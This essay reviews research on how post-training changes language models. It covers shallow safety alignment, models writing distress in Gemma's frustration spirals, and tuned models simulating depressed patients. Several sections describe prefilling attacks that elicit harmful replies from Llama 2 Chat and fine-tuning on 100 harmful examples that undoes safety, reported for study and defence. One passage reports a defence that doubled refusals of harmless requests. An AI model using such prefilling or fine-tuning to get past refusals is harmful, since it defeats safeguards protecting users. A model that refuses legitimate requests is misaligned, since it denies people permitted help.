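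*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the training objective as β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(*p* ‖ *p**) to prove that *p** maximizes it. The first term is the same for every *p*, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p**.

Suppose a base model, asked what nerve pain is like, gives a blunt account with probability 0.60 and a comforting one with probability 0.40. The reward for the comforting account is 4 points higher, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the comforting account's 0.40 by *e*⁴ (about 54.6), giving 21.84. The blunt account's figure stays at 0.60. Dividing by the total, 22.44, gives the blunt account a probability of about 0.027, or one sample in 37. Someone who asked the model a dozen times would probably get only comforting accounts. A heavier penalty weakens the effect, and with β at 2 the blunt account would still appear about one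 time in six.

Now split each reply into an opening *u* and a continuation *v*, and suppose the reward depends only on the opening. The formula becomes

*p**(*u*, *v* | *x*) = *p*₀(*u* | *x*) *p*₀(*v* | *u*, *x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *u*)/β ) / *Z*(*x*).

Adding up over all continuations gives the new probability of the opening:

*p**(*u* | *x*) = *p*₀(*u* | *x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *u*)/β ) / *Z*(*x*).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the reward and *Z*, and leaves

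*p**(*v* | *u*, *x*) = *p*₀(*v* | *u*, *x*).

Training has made the blunt opening about 22 times rarer, but the model still continues from it exactly as before. If a researcher prefilled that opening, the model would give the original account in full, including the stairs and the husband who stopped asking. The KL divergence in this example is about 0.78 at the choice of opening and zero at every later token. This is an idealised version of the pattern Qi and colleagues measured.

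Real rewards depend on more than the opening, though perhaps not much more. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that what distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones in training data often lies in the early tokens.

### When the reward covers the whole reply

If the reward also distinguishes between continuations of the same opening, it no longer cancels:

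*p**(*v* | *u*, *x*) = *p*₀(*v* | *u*, *x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *u*, *v*)/β ) / *Z*(*u*, *x*).

After a blunt opening, the base model might stay blunt to the end with probability 0.70 and turn to reassurance with probability 0.30. If raters look only at openings, training leaves those probabilities unchanged. If they read to the end and give the reassuring version 4 more points, the probability of staying blunt falls from 0.70 to about 0.041, or one in 24. Prefilling a blunt opening would then produce an account that starts like the patient's but ends in reassurance, because training has changed what follows the opening as well as making the opening rare.

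*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and also counts how helpful the reply is. Earlier refusal training rewarded a binary decision to comply or refuse. The newer reward also depends on later tokens, so results from Llama 2 may not carry over to newer assistants.

A finite reward cannot reduce a probability to zero in either version, because the exponential is always positive. Any reply the base model could give remains possible, however rare. But the formula describes output probabilities, not weights, and different parameter settings that produce the same probabilities may encode different information about pain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment does not establish that post-training affects only style or leaves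 core reasoning circuits unchanged.

The formula also assumes that training works perfectly. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from getting a model to match it, and training can fail to match even a well-chosen target. With an advantage of 20 points instead of 4, the blunt account would appear about once in 320 million samples. Training uses samples from the model, so it would practically never include one. Neither the reward nor the penalty meant to preserve the continuations of a blunt opening would then act on them, and they could drift as a side effect of changes made for other replies.

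### Why the later tokens get little training signal

Safety training gives the model almost no practice at refusing after it has begun a harmful reply. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for errors on every token of an example refusal, including the late ones, so the method alone doesn't explain why the training acts mainly on the opening. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the examples, because people who write training replies have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it rarely gets a low score for what it would have written after a different opening.

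Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training makes smaller corrections to tokens the model already predicts well. When the correct next token has probability *p*, the slope of the training penalty with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1, so the correction has size 1 − *p*. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the correction has size 0.95. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot fulfill your", the correction has size 0.02.

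They tested this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the average probability of the next token in base Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Their theorem assumes that this probability comes close to 1, but they consider values around 0.5 already high for ordinary prose. At 0.5 the correction is still half its maximum size, so predictable wording can explain only part of the pattern.

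Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. Let *h*ₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first *t* tokens. Young shows that the training signal at position *t* equals the covariance between *h*ₜ and the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more probable. If the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and the reward provides no training signal at that position. Young calls the last position that still affects the harm judgement the harm horizon. If raters mark down any account that opens with "It's like a drill in the bone, all day", whatever comes after, the horizon is the end of that sentence, and the rest of the account gets no signal from the reward.

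However, a model uses the same parameters at every position, so training that targets the first few tokens also changes the later ones. Young shows that these incidental changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm. The late divergence of 0.5 in Llama 3.1 might therefore have nothing to do with safety. It could still matter for testimony, because a change unrelated to harm might well alter how an account of pain sounds.

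Bach and colleagues propose that the cause lies in the structure of next-token training, and call it gradient concentration. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the parameters. On their account, early tokens get stronger gradients for two reasons. They depend on shorter stretches of preceding text, so the signal passes through less computation. They also influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive corrections from many positions, while a late token mostly affects only its own prediction.

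Pretraining has the same structure, but base models still learn to predict the later parts of documents well. These two mechanisms therefore can't be enough on their own, and the content of the examples and rewards must matter too. The direct evidence that training is incomplete at later positions is also rather weak. Bach and colleagues count "base-favored" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the tuned model. But any two distributions that differ will produce some of these, because both add up to 1. In harmful contexts the count was higher at the start of a reply (about 45) than later (about 35), although training had the most effect at the start. Most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting.

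Their intervention is more convincing because penalising base-favored tokens throughout generation cut the rate of harmful replies after prefilling from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.0 to 66.8.

### Elasticity

The amount of training data may matter as well. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them towards what they learned in pretraining. They compare the pretraining data and the tuning data to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches both, but the stiffer spring stretches less. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness, so that

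(size of dataset) × (change in the model's divergence from that dataset)

comes out about equal for the two. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the tuning data, a small amount of new training would damage the model's fit to the tuning data about 1,000 times as much. They derive this by treating the model as a program for compressing text, and they acknowledge that the derivation rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

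In one of two tests of this idea, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002.

The other experiment used film reviews, which are a little closer to testimony because they can describe the same thing cheerfully or gloomily. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the most positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but they became negative fastest and ended up more negative than the others. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

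A hundred reviews are too few to teach a model what a negative review is like, so the negative style must have survived the positive training. This counts in favour of the view that the training suppressed that style. It is less clear whether the model was returning to its pretrained state, because the negative reviews also pushed it towards negativity, and a base model writes both positive and negative reviews.

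Elasticity explains why tuning is easy to reverse, but it doesn't predict that tuning will mainly affect the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues connect the two. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 88.9 percent, and the first few tokens changed most. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, only 4.6 percent of replies were harmful.

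### Training that reaches later tokens

If the shallowness comes from the training examples, different examples should reduce it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training texts that no human would naturally write, many of which start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They trained Llama 2 Chat further on these, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier replies to them. This raised the KL divergence from the base model at tokens well into the reply. Higher divergence doesn't by itself mean a model is safer, so they also repeated the prefilling test.

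| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful replies before the extra training | Harmful replies after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's maths score barely changed, from 25.5 to 25.2, while its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5. The architecture and the basic next-token penalty stayed the same. Shallowness therefore results from how developers usually train models and isn't inherent to language models. Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the paper, warns in Princeton Engineering's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper constraints can make models less useful, and calls the choice "a careful balancing act".

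Safety training can affect more than the opening of a reply without erasing what the model learned. The extra examples teach the model to break off, which it can learn without losing what it would otherwise have written. Suppose similar training made an assistant interrupt every patient's account of nerve pain, after any number of words, with advice to see a specialist. Prefilling would no longer get the assistant to continue the account, but the model might still encode all of it.

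Young proposes an objective that adds a penalty at each position for failing to switch to words such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution raises the log-odds of those words by a fixed amount and leaves the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged. An increase of 4 takes a word like "Sorry" from 1 percent to about 36 percent. The patient's next word becomes less likely, but its probability relative to the other words she might have used stays the same. Young also notes that stopping halfway may sometimes be worse than finishing and adding context, which seems especially true of someone's account of pain.

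*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, makes use of the shallowness of safety training. It trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision before each reply. The training mostly changed this opening passage, and it raised the average share of safe replies to multi-turn attacks from 59.9 to 90.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous also rose, from 10.0 to 20.4 percent on one test. People who write about abuse or self-harm for legitimate reasons could easily be among those refused.

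Training a model to reason about safety before it answers can extend the change past the opening of the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high divergence from the starting model throughout replies to safety prompts and very low divergence on general prompts. But older behaviour can persist after this kind of training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. In the example they plot, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, unsafe replies had a lower average KL divergence from the starting model than safe ones.

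They then sampled eight replies to each prompt and kept the one whose internal activations least resembled the starting model's. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent across three benchmarks. The starting models were already tuned assistants, so the experiment doesn't show that the unsafe replies came from pretraining. But the same model could give a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, so the new training had made the old behaviour less frequent without removing it.

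## Do base models express more distress than the tuned models made from them?

If post-training hides distress, a tuned model should express less of it than its base model. Researchers compared three families of open models and found this pattern in two. In the third, tuning made the distress worse.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that tuned models wrote much more positive text than base models when given prompts about races and religions. But those prompts weren't about suffering, and general sentiment is a crude measure of distress.

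Base and tuned models are harder to compare in conversation, because a base model has had little training in taking turns. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with four more quiz questions, while a tuned model answers "Paris", so comparing the emotion in those two texts would be pointless. Researchers can avoid this problem by prefilling, which means giving both models the same conversation and the same start of a reply, then scoring only what each model adds.

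### Continuing the same unhappy reply

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, used this method to find out why Google's Gemma models express distress when users repeatedly tell them they are wrong. In one puzzle, the model must make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150, an impossible task. The user rejects every answer with a line such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picks out the most negative expression in each reply and rates it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (breakdown). A score of 5 or more counts as high frustration. "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", from the tuned Gemma 3 27B, scored 6. Over 70 percent of that model's eight-turn conversations reached high frustration, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

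To test whether the frustration came from pretraining or post-training, Soligo and colleagues took 20 of the tuned Gemma's high-frustration replies, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions. They made two openings from each puzzle reply, one ending after 20 tokens, while the tone was still neutral, and one ending at the first emotional words. For the text replies they used only the later cut, because the earlier one led to hardly any emotion. Claude Sonnet paraphrased the openings to reduce the influence of Gemma's phrasing on the results. The base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Olmo 3 32B then each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

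The three base models behaved similarly. None averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles. On the text questions, their averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for Olmo, and the share of high-frustration continuations was 5 percent for Qwen, 8 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Olmo. Tuning increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. From a neutral opening, 6 percent of the tuned Gemma's continuations were high-frustration, compared with 2 percent for its base model and 0 percent for the tuned Qwen and Olmo.

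With ten openings continued 50 times each, 6 and 2 percent are about 30 and 10 replies out of 500, so one or two provocative openings could account for much of the difference. Also, only the last reply in each conversation was paraphrased. The earlier turns kept Gemma's wording, which may have made it easier for the tuned Gemma to continue in the same way. Still, the tuned models differed so much in the full conversations that post-training is very probably the main cause, if the base models really are alike.

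Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that proviso, at least for Gemma's larger relative, Gemini. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data instead of Google's own, then ran a version of the rejection test. Negative emotion fell, and it made little difference which model had written the example replies. But the tuned model still expressed clearly more negative emotion than an Olmo base model fine-tuned on Olmo data, so both pretraining and the fine-tuning prompts seem to contribute.

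Reinforcement learning may matter less than supervised fine-tuning. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, also from 2026, versions of Gemini with only supervised fine-tuning scored about the same as the released versions on tests of refusals, cheating and other safety-related behaviour. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families.

A tuned model under strain may also slip back into writing like its base model. A comment under *Gemma Needs Help*, the forum post that summarises Soligo and colleagues' work, leaves this open. The prefilling results are evidence against a simple return to base behaviour, because the base model expressed high frustration in about 2 percent of continuations and the tuned Gemma did so three times as often.

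### Training the distress away with 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues next tried to calm the tuned Gemma. To collect calm replies, they added reassurance to the prompts, such as telling the model that proving a puzzle impossible counts as a win. Even with the reassurance, 10.5 percent of replies scored 5 or more for frustration. They kept only the replies that scored 0 or 1, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired calm replies with 280 frustrated ones to the same puzzles. After one pass of preference tuning on these pairs, the average share of high-frustration replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. Frustration also fell on text questions, although every pair came from a number puzzle.

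Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary examples, didn't reduce the distress. One version slightly increased it. That model's replies to some questions were more than twice as long as before, which may have left more room for emotion.

The pairs were rather mild. Two thirds of the rejected replies scored only 3, and one preferred reply with a score of 0 includes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The model mostly learned to prefer a composed apology to a somewhat more upset one, and this was enough to stop nearly all the breakdowns. That score of 0 also shows that the judge separates calm from distress only roughly, although a second model that rated 260 replies came within a point of the judge's score 78 percent of the time.

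Retraining on the 280 pairs suppressed Gemma's distress without erasing its ability to write it. Soligo and colleagues took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had the models continue them. The retrained model's continuations scored 5 or more 38 percent of the time. The original tuned Gemma's did so more often, and the base model's about as often as the retrained model's. Retraining also didn't lower Gemma's score on EmoBench, a test of understanding and responding to emotions.

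### How deep did the change go?

Soligo and colleagues tested whether suppression happens at the very end of Gemma's computation or much earlier. They repeated the preference tuning with adapters, small sets of extra trainable parameters, on only some of the model's 62 layers at a time. Adapters on the last 20 layers were not enough, but adapters on layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as adapters on every layer.

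Refusals seem easier than distress to change late in the network. Chen and colleagues matched Llama 2 Chat's safety by retraining only *U*, the final table that produces token scores, whereas a change confined to the final layers did little to reduce Gemma's distress. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and training methods.

Soligo and colleagues also measured emotion inside the model. They sorted about 1,200 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary under six basic emotions, including anger, fear and sadness. Then they applied *U* to activations from earlier layers, as if the model had to choose its next word at that point. For an emotion with a set of tokens *C*, the score is

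*E* = (1/|*C*|) Σ ( *s*ᵥ − μᵥ ) / σᵥ, with the sum running over every token *v* in *C*.

Here *s*ᵥ is the token's score at that layer, and μᵥ and σᵥ are its average and standard deviation over 500 samples of ordinary chat. A value of 1 means that the words for that emotion score, on average, one standard deviation higher than in ordinary chat. When tracking whole conversations, the researchers also subtracted the rise and fall that unrelated words shared.

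Researchers ran the original and retrained Gemma on the same frustrated conversation, so any difference came from the models. In the original, anger averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn, and sadness later replaced it. In the retrained model, no negative emotion averaged above 0.2. Across 12 such conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original's layers and about 0.5 in the retrained model's. In the original, these emotions were already high before the first emotional word appeared.

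The training therefore changed more than the last step. But the measurement tracks how strongly the activations favour emotional words, which is close to how likely the model is to write them next. A model could recognise despair in a passage, have no tendency to add to it, and score low. The unchanged EmoBench score suggests something like this happened. Soligo and colleagues say hidden emotions would be hard to detect reliably, because the only available check is the sentiment of the text. They also warn that in more capable models, training against emotional language could hide that language without changing whatever produces it.

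In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah found that Gemma 4 sounds far less frustrated than Gemma 3 under the same repeated rejections, though its frustration still rises as they continue. When they rewrote six of Gemma 4's earlier replies to sound frustrated, its next replies were much calmer, while Gemma 3 stayed just as frustrated. They don't know what Google changed.

This is weaker evidence of removal than it may seem, because Dhoot and Shah edited earlier turns and Gemma 4 still generated the opening of its next reply, where training often has the most effect. Soligo and colleagues' test made the model continue from the middle of a distressed reply. Gemma 4 might pass that test too, but Dhoot and Shah don't report trying it.

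### Continuing a human story

The models express all of this distress in the assistant's voice after failing tasks, and it depends heavily on criticism. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with "Okay" or "Go on", the average score stayed at about 1.7 on the same impossible puzzles. How readily a model berates itself for failing at arithmetic is poor evidence of how it would describe bereavement or chronic pain.

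A limited search found no study that compares how base and tuned models continue human diaries, illness narratives or accounts of grief. The closest match is *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website. The study cut each story at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through. The base version of Olmo 32B and the versions saved after each stage of post-training each wrote five continuations from every point. A classifier then gave every sentence one emotion label. The table shows the percentage of sentences with each kind of label for the *New Yorker* stories.

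| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Surprise, curiosity, confusion, realisation | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.0 |
| Fear, nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Sadness, grief, disappointment, remorse | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 45.1 |

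On these figures, the base model writes far more anger and far less sadness than the fully tuned one. But its continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors, so many of them can't have read like normal stories. Its anger also wasn't unusually high in the other two collections, where 12.2 and 9.7 percent of its sentences were angry, close to the human 11.2 and 9.9 percent. Full tuning cut those shares roughly in half, to 5.9 and 5.2 percent. These drops are probably a better guide to what tuning does to anger.

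The rise in sadness is partly a result of the labelling. Each sentence gets only one label, so when most of a model's sentences are labelled anger or surprise, few can be labelled sadness. Among the remaining sentences, sadness accounts for about 10 percent in the base model and 14 percent in the fully tuned one, a much smaller gap than the 2.0 and 10.9 percent measured across all sentences. The classifier also missed all four examples of grief in its test set, so the figures apply to sadness in general and hardly at all to grief.

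The comparison with human authors is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the base model's odd output. The fully tuned Olmo wrote sad sentences somewhat more often than the *New Yorker* authors did, so post-training hadn't removed sadness from its fiction. It wrote angry sentences less than half as often as they did. If testimony followed the same pattern, a tuned model continuing the pain patient's post would still express her sorrow, but much less of her fury at the consultant.

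Li and colleagues had to instruct the tuned models to continue the story, while the base model received only the story. To test whether this mattered, they put a similar instruction before the base model's text. On the *New Yorker* stories, this lowered the combined share of anger and surprise from 79.0 to 68.9 percent, still far above the fully tuned model's 20.7 percent. The instruction alone explains only a small part of the difference.

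The combined share of anger and surprise also fell in three other model families. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it fell on *New Yorker* stories from 55.1 percent in the base model to 32.8 percent in the tuned one. Soligo and colleagues used the larger Gemma 3, so the two results come from different models. But they suggest that one company's tuning can make a model's fiction calmer while making its assistant more likely to express despair.

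Tuning also made the stories more alike. When the fully tuned Olmo continued the same opening five times, its style varied 43 percent as much as the base model's. The combined share of anger and surprise differed by 17.8 percentage points across the three collections of human writing, but by only 3.3 points across the tuned model's continuations of them. This is closer to reshaping than to suppression, because the tuned model still writes emotional scenes but adapts them less to the story it is given. Li and colleagues didn't test whether readers notice the difference.

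### Which base models can outsiders obtain?

Anyone can download the base versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3. Soligo and colleagues used the older Qwen 2.5 for this part of their work because Qwen 3 32B has no public base version.

Access to the base models of the leading commercial systems is much narrower, and outsiders have to rely on what the developers choose to publish. Soligo and colleagues tested Gemini, Claude, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 only as finished assistants. Gemini showed self-critical spirals similar to Gemma's, but they couldn't check whether its base model did the same. Google DeepMind's own team could, because it had the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's researchers also had the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

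Olmo is the best open model for studying how tuning reduces distress, because its base model had the highest rate of high-frustration continuations on text questions, its tuned version is among the calmest, and its training data are public. Soligo and colleagues suggest studying which part of that training accounts for the difference.

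## Can a tuned model speak as a person who suffers?

Researchers who can't obtain a base model can still ask the tuned model to speak as someone else. They can give any chat assistant a persona prompt, such as "You are a woman six years into nerve pain after a back operation; answer as her", without access to the model's parameters or control over how the reply begins. Whether this recovers the base model's account of her pain depends on whether tuning hid that account or removed it.

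Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the patient is one of many characters a tuned model can still play, with the Assistant as the default. One way to write this is as a mixture over characters *c*:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(*c* | prompt) × P(reply | *c*, prompt).

On this view, post-training moves nearly all the weight in the first factor to the Assistant and leaves the patient's replies, in the second factor, roughly unchanged. A persona prompt moves weight back to the patient. Suppose the patient gives a blunt account 60 percent of the time and the Assistant 5 percent. If the prompt puts 90 percent of the weight on the patient and 10 percent on the Assistant, about 55 percent of the replies will be blunt.

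Some evidence from inside models supports this. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into separate features, and those trained on a base model usually still work on its tuned version. Marks and colleagues also cite the discovery of an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations that already existed in the base models, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Emotional conversations can move a tuned model away from the Assistant's end, so the character of a patient in a counselling session should be fairly easy to bring back. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make tuning seem to change the model less than it does.

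*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares base and tuned models as simulators of public opinion, raises a less hopeful possibility. A tuned model may play the Assistant playing the patient, which would limit her replies to the Assistant's idea of her. If the prompt put 30 percent of the weight on the patient, who was blunt 60 percent of the time, and 70 percent on an Assistant acting her part, who was blunt 5 percent of the time, only 21.5 percent of the replies would be blunt. The study can't yet distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that tuning narrows a model's output whatever character it plays.

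Simulated patients with depression are a fairly direct test because they portray human suffering itself. Trainee counsellors already practise on them.

### Training on conversations about depression

In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue that prompts alone can't make a general-purpose model a convincing patient. They think optimising these models to be positive, supportive and safe limits how well the models can imitate depressive speech, such as thoughts of self-harm or distorted thinking. In one of their sample conversations, GPT-4o plays a depressed student using an elaborate prompting system called Roleplay-doh. The student opens the way the counsellor should, with "Hello. Thanks for reaching out. How are you feeling today?"

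To get past the ceiling, they gathered 5,618 human conversations from Reddit depression forums, counselling videos, therapy transcripts and support chats between crowd workers. They kept 3,042 after selecting for depression and balancing severity levels. GPT-4o wrote a profile of the distressed person in each conversation, covering their situation, 18 possible symptoms and habits of thought such as catastrophising. Six experts checked a sample and accepted 85.2 percent of the traits, many as reasonable inferences. Only four people are recorded as widowed, though marital status is unknown for most.

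Liu and colleagues then trained the tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to produce the distressed person's side of each conversation. Two rounds of preference tuning followed. The first used 1,933 pairs of replies, one written from the correct profile and the other from a copy with 30 percent of its traits altered. The second used 250 of the choices made by ten mental health professionals, who chatted with the model and picked which of two replies was more like what a real depressed person with that profile would say.

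Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students compared the result, Eeyore, with two GPT-4o systems, Roleplay-doh and Patient-ψ, which builds its patients from the concepts of cognitive behavioural therapy. Eeyore scored highest on all five of their scales. Its lead was largest on not sounding like an AI and on subtle emotional expression, though with so few raters some of the differences weren't statistically significant. An automated interviewer, also using a scale from 1 to 5, gave all three systems almost the same scores.

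| How well the patient matched its profile | Eeyore | Roleplay-doh | Patient-ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.28 |
| Distorted thinking | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.23 |
| Overall severity of depression | 4.46 | 4.35 | 4.31 |

Liu and colleagues take the small gaps as a sign that the automated judge misses what experts notice. That seems likely, since all three systems received the same profiles and the experts' biggest complaints were about manner.

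Eeyore, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o, so a model doesn't have to be very large to speak as a patient. It's unclear whether tuning had suppressed this ability, because Liu and colleagues didn't test the base version of Llama or measure how much each stage of training contributed. Eeyore may have recovered something Llama learned in pretraining, or it may have learned to sound depressed from the 3,042 conversations.

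### Patients who recover too soon

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) ran seven tuned models inside both Roleplay-doh and Patient-ψ. Each simulated patient received a profile from the Eeyore data and talked with an AI counsellor for up to 16 turns. The researchers compared the results with the 1,398 human conversations behind the profiles. About two thirds of these are chats in which crowd workers sought support, and the rest are counselling transcripts. *PSI-Bench* describes the collection as crowd-sourced and acted, so the comparison is with people talking about distress, not with recordings of patients in treatment.

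Another model labelled every patient message as positive, negative or neutral. The simulated patients' messages were overwhelmingly negative at first, but positive ones had increased rapidly by the fourth turn. In the human conversations, negative messages declined slowly, and 30 to 50 percent of people wrote something neutral at any given turn. The simulated patients almost never wrote anything neutral after their first message.

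The model also sorted messages by therapeutic stage, from being stuck in a problem, through reflecting on it, to seeing it differently. More than 40 percent of the human messages were still at the "stuck" stage throughout the 16 turns, while the simulated patients began to leave it around the third turn. A simulated version of the woman with nerve pain would describe her coping strategies before she had told the counsellor about the stairs. Simulated patients also wrote longer messages, averaging between 64 and 319 words depending on the system, compared with 18 for people.

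Hoang and colleagues scored each patient's vocabulary by the average number of words the patient produced before repetition reduced the share of different words to 72 percent. The human scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 23.8, compared with about 7 to 10 for the simulated patients. But the humans wrote far less, which makes their individual scores noisier, and their conversations came from three quite different sources. Together, these differences could explain a good part of the gap.

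The drift towards positive feeling is harder to dismiss. It also appeared with a second AI counsellor, though a human counsellor might have consoled the simulated patients less. Twenty mental health professionals also supported the overall ranking of the simulators. When Hoang and colleagues showed them excerpts from two simulators at least four places apart, the majority preferred the higher-ranked one in 92 percent of cases. The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished, too self-aware and too quick to propose solutions.

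Larger models weren't reliably better. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B ranked first, and the smaller of two open models from OpenAI beat the larger one under both prompting systems. Larger models have presumably learned more about depression, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain their worse performance. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models write patients so coherent that they sound like therapists. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) similarly found that simulated patients with respiratory complaints got the clinical content largely right but differed from human actors in style and emotional expression.

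### How twelve personas scored 3.92 out of 5

Clinicians rated the patients in *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez and colleagues, 2025) more favorably. The researchers worked with three clinical psychologists to design twelve personas with depression ranging from minimal to severe. Each has a biography, a score on a standard depression inventory, up to four main symptoms, a way of speaking and a set of sample dialogues. Two other clinical psychologists talked with every persona and rated it from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. The mean rating was 3.92. Fluency averaged 4.4, and "humanness", the lowest of the seven, averaged 3.6.

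These ratings don't contradict PSI-Bench, because the psychologists judged one persona at a time against their own sense of what a patient is like, with no human conversations for comparison. Twelve personas can each be plausible and still be far too similar. The Eeyore raters would also have had trouble noticing such similarity, since each worked with a single profile.

*The Average Patient* (2026) tested the TalkDep personas for this. It had 17 models fill in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and a similar questionnaire for anxiety. It then compared the variation among simulated patients with the variation among real respondents who had the same total score, so that differences in severity couldn't distort the result. With the TalkDep personas, every model's simulated patients varied less than real people,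 by a factor of 1.6 to 4.8.

Wang and colleagues also interviewed the personas as played by seven of the models. Personas labelled moderate or severe appeared to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in 81 to 100 percent of interviews. Among real respondents with the same totals, the figure was 45 to 80 percent. The researchers had given each persona no more than four main symptoms because real patients rarely have all of them, but the models added the others.

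An inequality shows where variety can come from. If Π is the persona text and *X* is a completed questionnaire with answers *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, then

H(*X*) ≤ I(Π; *X*) + Σ H(*X*ₖ | Π).

H(*X*) is the entropy of the questionnaires in bits, which measures how varied they are. I(Π; *X*) is the amount of information the answers carry about the persona, and the last term adds up the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed. A prompt that gives only the severity of the depression (mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe) can contribute at most 2 bits. Any further variety has to come from randomness, and the models' answers have little of it. When the study named only a severity, the models' answers to a single item averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits of entropy, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for people with the same totals.

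Better prompts made the interviews more varied. When five of the models received a real respondent's answers as private background, the interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variety in those answers. The models could speak, for example, as a depressed woman who sleeps well but can't stop blaming herself, though they hardly ever came up with such a person unprompted.

People who are only acting don't seem to have this problem. In an earlier experiment, researchers told uninjured students that an injury would earn them a tuition discount, and asked them to fill in a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. The uninjured students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. The 17 models, told to answer as an injured student, gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. The gap is large, though there were only 39 pretenders.

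### Was the variety there before tuning?

None of these depression studies includes a base model, so they can't show whether tuning reduced the variety. The studies of tuning are about other subjects.

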